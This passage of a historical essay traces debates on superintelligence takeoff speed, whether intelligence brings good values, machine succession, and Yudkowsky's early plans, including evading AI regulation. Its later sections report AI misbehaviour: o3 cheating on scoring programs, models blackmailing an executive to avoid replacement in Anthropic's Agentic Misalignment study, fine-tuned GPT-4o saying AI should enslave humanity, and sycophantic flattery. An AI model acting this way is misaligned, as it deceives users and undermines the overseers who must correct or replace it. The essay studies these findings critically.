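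Vinge replied that such minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure, and that some apparently fixed barriers might be misconceptions. This is plausible for a mind that already has factories and robots, but Vinge didn't explain how a mind would get them without human help. Hanson complained to the list that Vinge held dramatic opinions about speed and was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. That was a little unfair, since Vinge had given his analogy with evolution, although the analogy doesn't provide a rate.

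Friction also slows some dangers more than others. A machine that needs ten years to rebuild the world's industry might need only a few days to copy itself onto thousands of computers. More's argument therefore gives better grounds for expecting slow economic change than for expecting people to have time to correct a mistake.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length. "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge so productive that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work.

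The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to improve his own team's tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had a better head start, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

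Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a mouse helps an engineer with a small part of the work but doesn't improve the brain that does the rest. He thought human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not because they differed in recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further growth. An AI that improved its own thinking, he argued, would have a much tighter loop.

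Both men agreed on many of the conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead. Early winners must be able to use their gains to win again, and a few crucial design choices must matter more than many small ones. Leaks of information make a single winner less likely, because others can copy the best ideas. Hanson thought leaks were one reason farming and industry spread to many groups, whereas one form of life seems to have eliminated all others early in the Earth's history.

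In 1998, Sandberg set out demanding conditions for a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. No other technology can be able to stop it, even by helping people hide from it. The owner must be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival project, and willing to use the technology despite desperate counterattacks. The United States did not meet these conditions with nuclear weapons. Sandberg also argued that development needs specialists in so many fields that a small group could hardly outpace everyone else. That argument supports Hanson against Yudkowsky, unless a group can make its own specialists by copying an AI.

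The AI industry of 2026 fits parts of both accounts. Several large companies compete closely at the top, and they depend on vast numbers of chips and the accumulated work of many researchers. This is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's small team. But these companies now use AI to improve AI, the feedback loop that Yudkowsky thought Engelbart lacked.

### AI's effect on AI research in 2026

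In 1998, Vinge wrote that one sign that the Singularity was truly developing would be that the most effective research groups no longer suffered from a shortage of scientists and engineers. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 OpenAI report, gives figures that bear on this. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their AI coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. The agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them, and people remained central to the work.

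METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports faster progress on its own tests. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. In March 2025, it had estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months.

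Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour tidy tasks whose results a computer can check. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's agents succeed on only 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, which supports his claim about shorter horizons. But that rate doubled in seven months, so agents are also improving quickly at real research.

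The most direct evidence on speed comes from internal data that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shared with METR for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but called that figure very uncertain. METR also warned that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

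Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing this evidence might show other developers how to go faster. His worry fits Hanson's view that leaked information helps rivals catch up.

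In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. But if they are even roughly right, the contrast with a company that has only doubled its pace fits More's argument. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for training runs, computing time and other people's decisions.

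Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its research. Its October report found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) reports that an index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but that the difference was not statistically significant. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed human correction. In November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The company had released new models in between, so both statements may be true, but the October report deserves more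 weight because it gives measurements.

Progress at Anthropic surprised some forecasters who already expected AI to speed up research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, a revised forecast from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. AI had not yet replaced the best human AI researchers, so this forecast leaves a large chance that AI will go from replacing them to surpassing experts in virtually every field within about a year.

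This evidence counts against a takeoff in hours from a small program that nobody is watching, because AI has been speeding up research for many months while people supply the direction, money and chips. At least for AI research, it also counts against Hanson's confidence in 1998 that better tools would not speed up progress. A doubled pace does not show which row of the table will prove right, because the next improvements may be harder to make than the last. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

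Even a transition that lasts years can leave too little time for checking. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that each stronger model helps to produce the next one sooner, so developers have less time to test a model before it starts work on its successor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had not believed when it published its report in August. If they had, Anthropic would have learned of it months after it happened.

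### Losing control without a jump

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI makes a sudden leap or tries to seize power. Companies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that relies on taxing their wages.

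The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that rely on AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI systems could produce much of the culture that shapes what voters want. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it, since a firm that keeps slower human managers may lose customers to one that does not. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe.

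People could still defend their influence by owning shares, voting and passing laws, and they could ask loyal AI systems to warn them if they were losing it. Pensioners keep political power in many countries although they no longer work, but those countries still depend on other people. A warning would help only if people could agree to give up some of the advantages of automation. The argument does not show that disempowerment is likely, only that a soft takeoff is not safe simply because it is slow. If a country spent thirty years automating its factories, offices and army, its citizens might see the danger clearly but find that strikes no longer had any effect.

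## Whether greater intelligence would bring better values

Losing control to superhuman minds, quickly or slowly, would be much less alarming if those minds were sure to act well. In 1998 Yudkowsky argued that they would, because a more intelligent mind would be better at working out what is right and would then do it. He concluded that people should build one as soon as they could. Within about three years he had reversed his priorities and was writing mainly about how to keep a machine from having the wrong goals.

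### The argument in 1998

Yudkowsky never set the argument out in steps, but his writings of that year contain these:

1. Moral questions have true answers.
2. A more intelligent mind is better at finding them.
3. A mind that finds out what is right will act on it.
4. A superintelligence will therefore do what is right, whatever that means for humanity.

Yudkowsky held that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths survive an increase in intelligence better than errors do. He argued that a machine that kept redesigning itself would compare the goals someone had simply given it with goals it had reasons for. If an arbitrary goal lost that comparison once, nothing would restore it. He gave an 85 per cent chance that rational goals are certain to win beyond some level of intelligence, at least for the kinds of self-improving AI that people could design. He thought it was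 wishful thinking to expect to go on enjoying chocolate after the Singularity.

Yudkowsky accepted that better values might not favour human beings. In his comment on Vinge, he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity: "But if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He thought that if superintelligences exterminated humanity, their reasons would be so good that any victim who became equally intelligent would agree to die. But he wrote that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality depends on the observer and comes from evolution instead of logic.

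He later traced the idea to his childhood. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls that his parents told him experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence, and that he thought they were refusing to face facts. He reasoned that nobody could explain to a chimpanzee the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. He concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality". The chimpanzee example shows that some moral reasoning requires intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence is enough for good conduct, since a swindler may understand the Prisoner's Dilemma very well.

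### Interim goals

Yudkowsky had a second argument for going ahead even if he was unsure that life had any meaning. As he reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he assumed that if nothing matters, every outcome has a value of zero. Let *p* be the probability that some things really do matter, and *V*(*A*) the value of an act *A* if they do:

*EV*(*A*) = *p* × *V*(*A*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

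As long as *p*, the probability that life has a meaning, is above zero, it reduces the value of every act in the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. Yudkowsky therefore thought he could act as if life certainly had a meaning. People had argued about that meaning for thousands of years without settling it, so he concluded that the best act was to build a superintelligence that could find out.

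The formula wrongly assigns a value of zero to building the machine if there is no objective good. Suppose that *p* is one half, and that building the machine is worth 10 if there is an objective good. The formula gives 5, so building looks worthwhile. But if there is no objective good and the machine uses everyone as raw material, people who wanted to live have still lost something. If that loss counts as 100, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −45.

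Yudkowsky designed an AI around the same reasoning. Its programmers would give it no final purpose. It would start with the idea that some goal might be worth pursuing and that greater intelligence would help it find out which, so its interim goal would be to raise its own intelligence. He considered this a safety measure because the AI would lose its reason to pursue the interim goal and become inert if it concluded that nothing had value or if its reasoning went wrong. He gave a moderate probability to superintelligences falling silent because they had discovered that life is meaningless.

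He thought that imposing a goal was much more dangerous. A machine ordered to serve humans might keep following the order while the meanings of "serve" and "humans" changed, until it was exterminating people or serving robots. He compared building in an illogical goal to telling a machine that two and two make five, which would lead it to prove that five equals zero. His "Prime Directive" for AI was never to lie to an AI, and never to try to control it except with truthful logic.

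The warning about words was sound, and later researchers spent years on the problem of specifying goals. But the interim goal of gaining more intelligence first was also dangerous. A machine with that goal can use all the computing hardware it can build, so it might take the Earth apart for materials before working out whether it should. There is also little reason to expect a mind whose reasoning has gone wrong to notice the fault and stop.

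### Machine heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted the replacement of humanity for a different reason. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and expected people to retire in their favour as parents do. His view requires only that the machines carry on something their makers value, not that moral truths exist.

*Robot* also describes "Exes", human minds that have moved into machines and compete fiercely in space, banned from returning to Earth. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that nobody could enforce the ban in the long run. He feared that people who stayed in their own bodies would be at the mercy of those who had left theirs.

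The most prominent recent defender of machine succession is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training a machine by rewarding some of its actions. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single government or agreed plan, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton suggested that people could choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them. Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, asks for more than Sutton does. He wants a "worthy successor", which would have to be conscious and able to go on developing.

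Sutton's four reasons concern whether succession will happen, and they would hold equally well if it were a disaster. The comparison with children is also weakest on values, which matter most here. Children share their parents' biology and usually spend years in their care, yet they often reject their parents' values. Engineers have to deliberately build any resemblance to humans into a machine. If the machine has no experiences, there would also be nobody to benefit from the inheritance Moravec describes.

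### Truth, discovery and motivation

Yudkowsky's belief in moral truth is respectable among philosophers. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, while 26 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. One opponent, J. L. Mackie, argued in 1977 that objective values would be very strange, unlike anything else in the universe, and that moral claims are therefore all false.

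It is harder to say how intelligence would find these facts. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagines a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a superintelligence could end the quarrel by finding out which side is safer. Many real moral disputes also depend partly on facts, and greater intelligence would help with them. It would help less if one party valued freedom above safety and the other did not, because accident statistics could not show which to prefer.

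Moral philosophers mostly test their theories against judgements about particular cases, such as the judgement that torturing a child for fun is wrong. A machine that started with no such judgements would have nothing to test its moral theories against. Yudkowsky later recognized this difficulty. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he writes that he had pictured a "ghost of perfect emptiness" reasoning its way to morality, without asking where it would get a procedure for doing so if its programmers could not supply one.

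The most doubtful claim is that knowing what is right makes a mind do it. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act and only shows people how to get what they already want. Many philosophers disagree, and hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. But even they usually accept that other desires can be stronger, as when people knowingly do wrong.

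In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky describes a mistake behind this premise, one of many he later found in his argument. He had thought of "should" as a pure force that would move any mind that understood it, and had assumed, without noticing, that this force was what people mean by "right". But an argument that moved every possible mind might have nothing to do with kindness, and "kindness is good" might be true and still not motivate a machine.

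Someone who thought each of the three premises was 80 per cent likely, even assuming the others were true, should think it only 51 per cent likely that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is a weak basis for an irreversible act, especially since Yudkowsky accepted that the right course might include human extinction.

### From park benches to paperclips

Bostrom rejected the link between intelligence and motivation in the same 1998 discussion. He wrote that it was a mistake to think a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and choose some worthier purpose. Such a tendency was at most a law of human psychology, he argued, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He therefore gave the example of a machine whose only goal was park benches, though he thought someone would have to make a serious mistake to build one.

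Bostrom took the possibility more seriously in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where the arbitrary goal was now to make as many paperclips as possible. He wrote that a superintelligence might lack goodwill towards humanity because its makers built it to serve only themselves, or because a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing its goals. In the second case, it might turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal.

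In the same paper, Bostrom granted much of what Yudkowsky had claimed about discovery. He wrote that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions better than people can, to the extent that people can answer them by reasoning and weighing evidence. He denied only that it would care about the answers. A paperclip maker might understand moral philosophy perfectly and see that acting on it would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom therefore recommended giving the machine goodwill towards people as its highest goal from the start.

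In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom turned this into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. He allowed for exceptions, such as that a very simple mind cannot hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. He argued that even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could have this skill and still lack whatever else full rationality requires.

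The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that arguments for existential risk use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines could overpower humanity assumes a general intelligence that can think about anything, while the claim that a machine could have any goal assumes a narrower skill at achieving whatever goals it has. They argued that a generally intelligent machine could also question its goals. It probably could, but it would need some standard to judge them by. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it will judge any change of goal by whether the change would lead to more paperclips, and will usually reject it.

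The thesis concerns which minds are possible. Someone who accepts it cannot expect a machine to become good merely by becoming more intelligent. However, the thesis does not imply that most AI systems will have bad goals, since engineers do not choose minds at random.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The change is visible in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky published on 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. In the revised text, he wrote that he had once felt sure that a superintelligent mind would be "super-ethical", and added "probably true" in brackets. He had also been sure that this would show itself as kindness and love, to which he added "unknown". Now that he had invented Friendly AI, he wrote, things had become "a bit more complicated". He still refused to hope for a human paradise that went against the ultimate good.

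In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky writes that his doubt began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life was meaningless. On his own theory this did not matter, since respecting anyone's wishes would not be especially right in a meaningless universe. But such people had a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one. One of them might be Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to be killed by an AI he had funded out of kindness.

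He set out to write a fallback morality for the AI to follow if pure logic gave it no motives. To do so, he had to think for the first time about how programmers could give a machine a particular morality. He says this work changed his mind more than his reasons for starting it did, because morality gradually stopped seeming mysterious once he had to specify it.

Yudkowsky told this story in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He criticized his younger self less for valuing intelligence than for relying on ideas he could not define. He had excused this by saying that the world was in danger and that he was using the best concepts available. By 2008 he thought it was wrong to build a superintelligence on a vague understanding, even the best one available. He had a stake in how the story was told, and he warns that he was assembling old thoughts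 with a newer mind, but the hedges in the *Principles* support his dates.

### Creating Friendly AI

Yudkowsky published the new approach in June 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*. He wanted an AI that would benefit people and not harm them, however intelligent it became. This ruled out safeguards that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because they would fail as it improved.

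He also asked designers to reverse their usual idea of caution. To estimate income cautiously, the owner of a toll bridge assumes that half as many drivers will come as expected, but a cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster expects AI to improve slowly and to need human help, but a cautious designer should prepare for a machine that becomes superintelligent within hours, controls advanced nanotechnology and cannot be switched off. The designer should also assume that the programmers will make fundamental philosophical mistakes.

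Yudkowsky divided the problem into three parts:

- Content is what the AI needs to know to make a particular decision well.
- Acquisition is its ability to learn such content.
- Structure is whatever makes it want to learn.

Yudkowsky thought structure was the only part of the problem unique to Friendly AI. Researchers would have to solve much of the rest anyway to build a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous. An AI with a good structure would want its programmers to correct it, which would let it recover from their errors. In 1998 he had taken for granted that a mind would want to learn what is right and act on it, but he now treated that wish as something engineers had to build.

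For the AI's goals, Yudkowsky assumed "volition-based Friendliness", meaning that the AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that a person does not want, and should try to grant people's requests. Critics might reply that a machine could kill everyone to solve a mathematical problem, like Bostrom's giant calculator. Yudkowsky answered that this example is frightening only because every listener can tell that the machine has behaved badly, and that if programmers could give an AI the understanding behind that judgement, it would recognize the mistake too. But by a distinction he himself later drew, a machine can recognize that people would object and still carry on, unless its structure makes their objection affect what it does.

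### Hibbard's loving machines

Hibbard wanted machines to love people. He rejected fixed laws like Asimov's because every law is ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes like a lawyer. Under his 2001 plan, simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as a permanent emotion, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The more powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and they would have no values in their own interests.

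He immediately saw that a machine that tried to raise average happiness might kill unhappy people. So he proposed a mother's love for her children as the model, because she values each child and gives the most attention to those who need it most.

Politics was central to Hibbard's disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that wealthy companies and governments would own the most powerful machines and design them to pursue profit or military power, and that only public pressure and regulation could prevent this. He also complained that the guidelines relied on words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them, and that an AI could work out what friendliness meant only after it was superintelligent.

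Yudkowsky replied the next day that the theory was "confessedly incomplete". He did not think regulation would help. He argued that anyone who could give a machine a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represented all humanity, and anyone who could not choose its values would lose control of it. He concluded that people fighting over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also wanted an AI capable of moral progress, since a machine that preserved the morality of 1900 would have kept women and black Americans from voting.

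Hibbard's point about power has held up better than this reply suggests. A company may learn to make a machine that reliably obeys its owner before anyone learns to make one that represents humanity, and the owner may prefer the obedient machine.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on the technical question. He objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces would satisfy Hibbard's machine as well as happy people would. The plan would seem to work until the machine was powerful enough to replace the people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that linked happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

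The example works because he cares about his wife and uses the sound only to learn how she is. A machine that cares about the signal itself would look after people only as long as that was the easiest way to get the signal, and greater intelligence would help it find an easier one. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) protested that Yudkowsky was confusing reinforcement learning in general with one type of neural network, but Yudkowsky's objection applies to any reward that a machine can obtain without doing what its designers meant.

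Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different fault in his proposal, which was that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this made the dispute over smiling faces moot. A mild version of this problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. The company had added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs up.

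The two sides ended on good terms. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's list of his writings, records that in December 2012 the Singularity Institute gave him a prize for the best AI safety paper at a conference, and he became one of its research associates.

### Goertzel's Voluntary Joyous Growth

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) wanted to avoid tying the future to human nature. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, he considered a machine that would only maximize happiness, but worried that it would produce nothing but one endless wave of pleasure. He therefore added growth as a goal, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He admitted that such a machine would probably not keep the human race, since people are far from maximally happy. His final principle, "Maximize happiness, growth and choice", added a third goal.

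Goertzel's values of happiness, growth and choice protect people only if choice has enough weight. Suppose a superintelligence could use humanity's matter to run other minds. This would add 50 units of happiness and 50 of growth, but reduce choice by 80 units because people refuse. If all three values count equally, the gain of 100 exceeds the loss of 80, and the machine goes ahead. If choice counts one and a half times as much, the loss is 120 and people survive. Goertzel did not fix the weights. When two beings' wishes conflicted, he favoured the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth, which would seldom be the human.

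Yudkowsky thought in 1998 that logic could supply a final goal. Goertzel disagreed, holding that reasoning about ethics always ends in a premise that someone has chosen without a reason. But he thought some values were "universal attractors", patterns that tend to appear in many complex systems. He counted moderate compassion among them, because members of a small tribe survive better if they help each other. Hatred of outsiders has also evolved in tribes, so a value can be common without being good. Goertzel acknowledged that attractors may contradict one another.

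Goertzel also criticized a theory modelled on Yudkowsky's, which he called Humane AI after Yudkowsky complained that an earlier draft had misrepresented his own. In Humane AI, the machine takes its values from what people wish they were. Most people wish to believe in God, Goertzel wrote, and he did not want to pass that belief on to a machine. Asking instead what people would wish if they were wiser requires someone to say what counts as wiser. Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which Yudkowsky published later that year, has the same difficulty.

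### Evidence from capable models

By 2025 language models could discuss ethics fluently, so researchers could begin to see whether knowing what is right goes with doing it. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tests, for example by finding the answer that the scoring program had already worked out. When METR asked the model ten times whether the user had wanted this, it answered no every time.

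Anthropic published a starker experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, in the same month. It placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm that was about to replace them, and let them discover an executive's affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure does not indicate how often models would try blackmail in ordinary use.

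Results like these count against the idea that recognizing an act as wrong is enough to make a mind avoid it. A defender of that idea can reply that the models repeat what people have written about ethics without truly understanding it. But if so, a machine could reason about morality as well as most people do and still lack the kind of understanding that would make it safe.

Experiments on training give some support to orthogonality. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. This did not happen when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class. A small amount of extra training changed the model's apparent values far more than its abilities. The experiment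 also suggests that values are not independent of one another in practice, since training the model in one bad behavior led to many others.

Other findings are harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that the preferences of more capable models were more consistent and more alike. This could be because intelligence leads minds towards the same moral truths, or because companies train their models on much the same text. Some of the shared preferences, such as valuing people's lives differently according to their country, were hardly moral truths. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned, the more their failures varied from one attempt to the next. This looks more like confusion than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, as in Bostrom's example of the paperclip maker.

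These experiments do not show whether moral truths exist. They also cannot refute Yudkowsky's original 1998 claim, because he said rational goals would prevail at some unknown level of intelligence, which may be far above that of any existing model. If there is such a level, developers will have to build and control many powerful systems below it before they reach it.

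## Building superintelligence first or giving up the research

Hurrying towards a superintelligence seems reckless if greater intelligence does not guarantee good values. Some early writers wanted to hurry anyway, because they expected another disaster to come first and thought only a superior mind could prevent it. Others feared many of the same technologies and concluded that people should stop developing them.

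### Good's opening line and his reversal

Good began his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He had seen early computers help to defeat Germany, and he wrote the paper a few years after the Cuban missile crisis. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker Barrat suggests that Good hoped a better machine could rescue people again. But in 1962 Good had written that intelligent machines would have to give economic and political advice partly to make up for problems they caused themselves, such as unemployment.

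In 1998 a computing society gave Good an award and asked him for a short biography. He wrote one in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but his assistant later gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good recalled his opening line and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

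The note gives no fuller argument, so it is better evidence of Good's opinion than of what will happen. But it points to a weakness in his earlier position. Building the machine early helps only if its builders have time to make it docile, and a race takes that time away.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky made the most detailed case for building first in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000. It has four premises:

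1. Nanotechnology is the technology most likely to wipe out humanity.
2. A superintelligence could prevent this.
3. People can build an AI before anyone builds nanotechnological weapons.
4. AI is the smaller danger.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky argued that powerful organizations would develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could, keep it from everyone else, and use it for blackmail or attack. He thought the Cold War never became open war because nuclear weapons have built-in limits, which nanoweapons would lack. He also expected weapons to arrive before cures, because a device that works in the open air is much simpler than one that works safely inside a human body.

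*Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, a message to the Extropians list, describes how this might happen. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, succeeds, and the American government confiscates the invention. The government then conquers the world or keeps the secret, unless the secret leaks and a rival launches a nuclear strike to stop the government. The writer expected either a dictatorship or a war. The story is plausible, but it is little help in judging how likely these events are. Yudkowsky admitted in the *Plan* that he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or what it could do at each one.

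He compared the technologies by asking when each would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first:

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| Useful work by people whose brains were enhanced in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

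On these figures, AI would arrive about ten years too late. But Yudkowsky thought that money and effort could speed up AI much more easily than uploading, so he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. He considered these dates the probable deadline for building AI before more destructive technologies arrived, not the most likely dates for AI.

To move so quickly, he wanted a whole industry to develop AI, much as companies and volunteers had built up the Web. The first products would be free tools that helped programmers find mistakes in their code. Companies would adopt these tools to save money, and improving them would bring a self-improving AI closer. He guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start and $300,000 would keep the project going for three years. After he founded the Singularity Institute, he added a note calling much of this obsolete, because a small private team might be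 able to do the whole job.

The fourth premise received the least argument. Yudkowsky wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. This was easier to accept while he still expected a superintelligence to discover what was right and do it. He later gave up that belief, which meant the *Plan* might only replace one cause of extinction with another. Even so, he did not call for a ban. The table of contents of his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) marks relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

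An appendix to the *Plan* explains how he chose between futures, with an example that shows how much depends on the alternative to a Singularity. One action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to a Singularity with a probability of 50. Another leads to war with a probability of 20 per cent and to a Singularity with a probability of 45. Suppose that a Singularity is worth 100, a war is worth nothing, and a future with neither is worth *x*:

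First action: 50 + 0.2*x*

Second action: 45 + 0.35*x*

The second, more cautious action is better whenever *x* is above about 33. Someone who thinks humanity could live tolerably for a long time without either event should therefore choose caution. Yudkowsky thought it could not. He called life as we know it "meta-unstable" and expected it to end in either self-destruction or better minds.

### Evading regulation and surviving in space

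Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly to the prospect of a Singularity. He wanted his supporters to oppose regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. He wanted them to store copies of their work in several countries and be ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. Under a complete ban, programmers could go underground and send in encrypted code anonymously. He had already dropped a plan to run the final program across the internet, partly because it would have given regulators a tempting target.

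These preparations support Vinge's view that bans fail, since even a few determined programmers could plan to evade one. They also mean Yudkowsky was willing to impose an enormous risk on people who had tried to refuse it through their governments.

If nanotechnology came first, the *Plan* called for "survival stations", most likely in space. A station would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a new society, and be ready before military nanotechnology existed. Yudkowsky put the survival of the species ahead of the survival of individuals, including himself, reasoning that any surviving society would eventually build an AI. He proposed designing the stations in advance so that people could launch them soon after nanotechnology made them affordable. In the short term, he thought the project might fund a paper on the subject.

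He thought a more effective fallback was for programmers to design a crude AI in advance and run it as soon as nanotechnology supplied much faster computers. Its speed might make up for its lack of intelligence until it could improve itself. A third fallback was an archive of AI research in Australia, which he thought might survive a nuclear war.

### Changing the order of inventions

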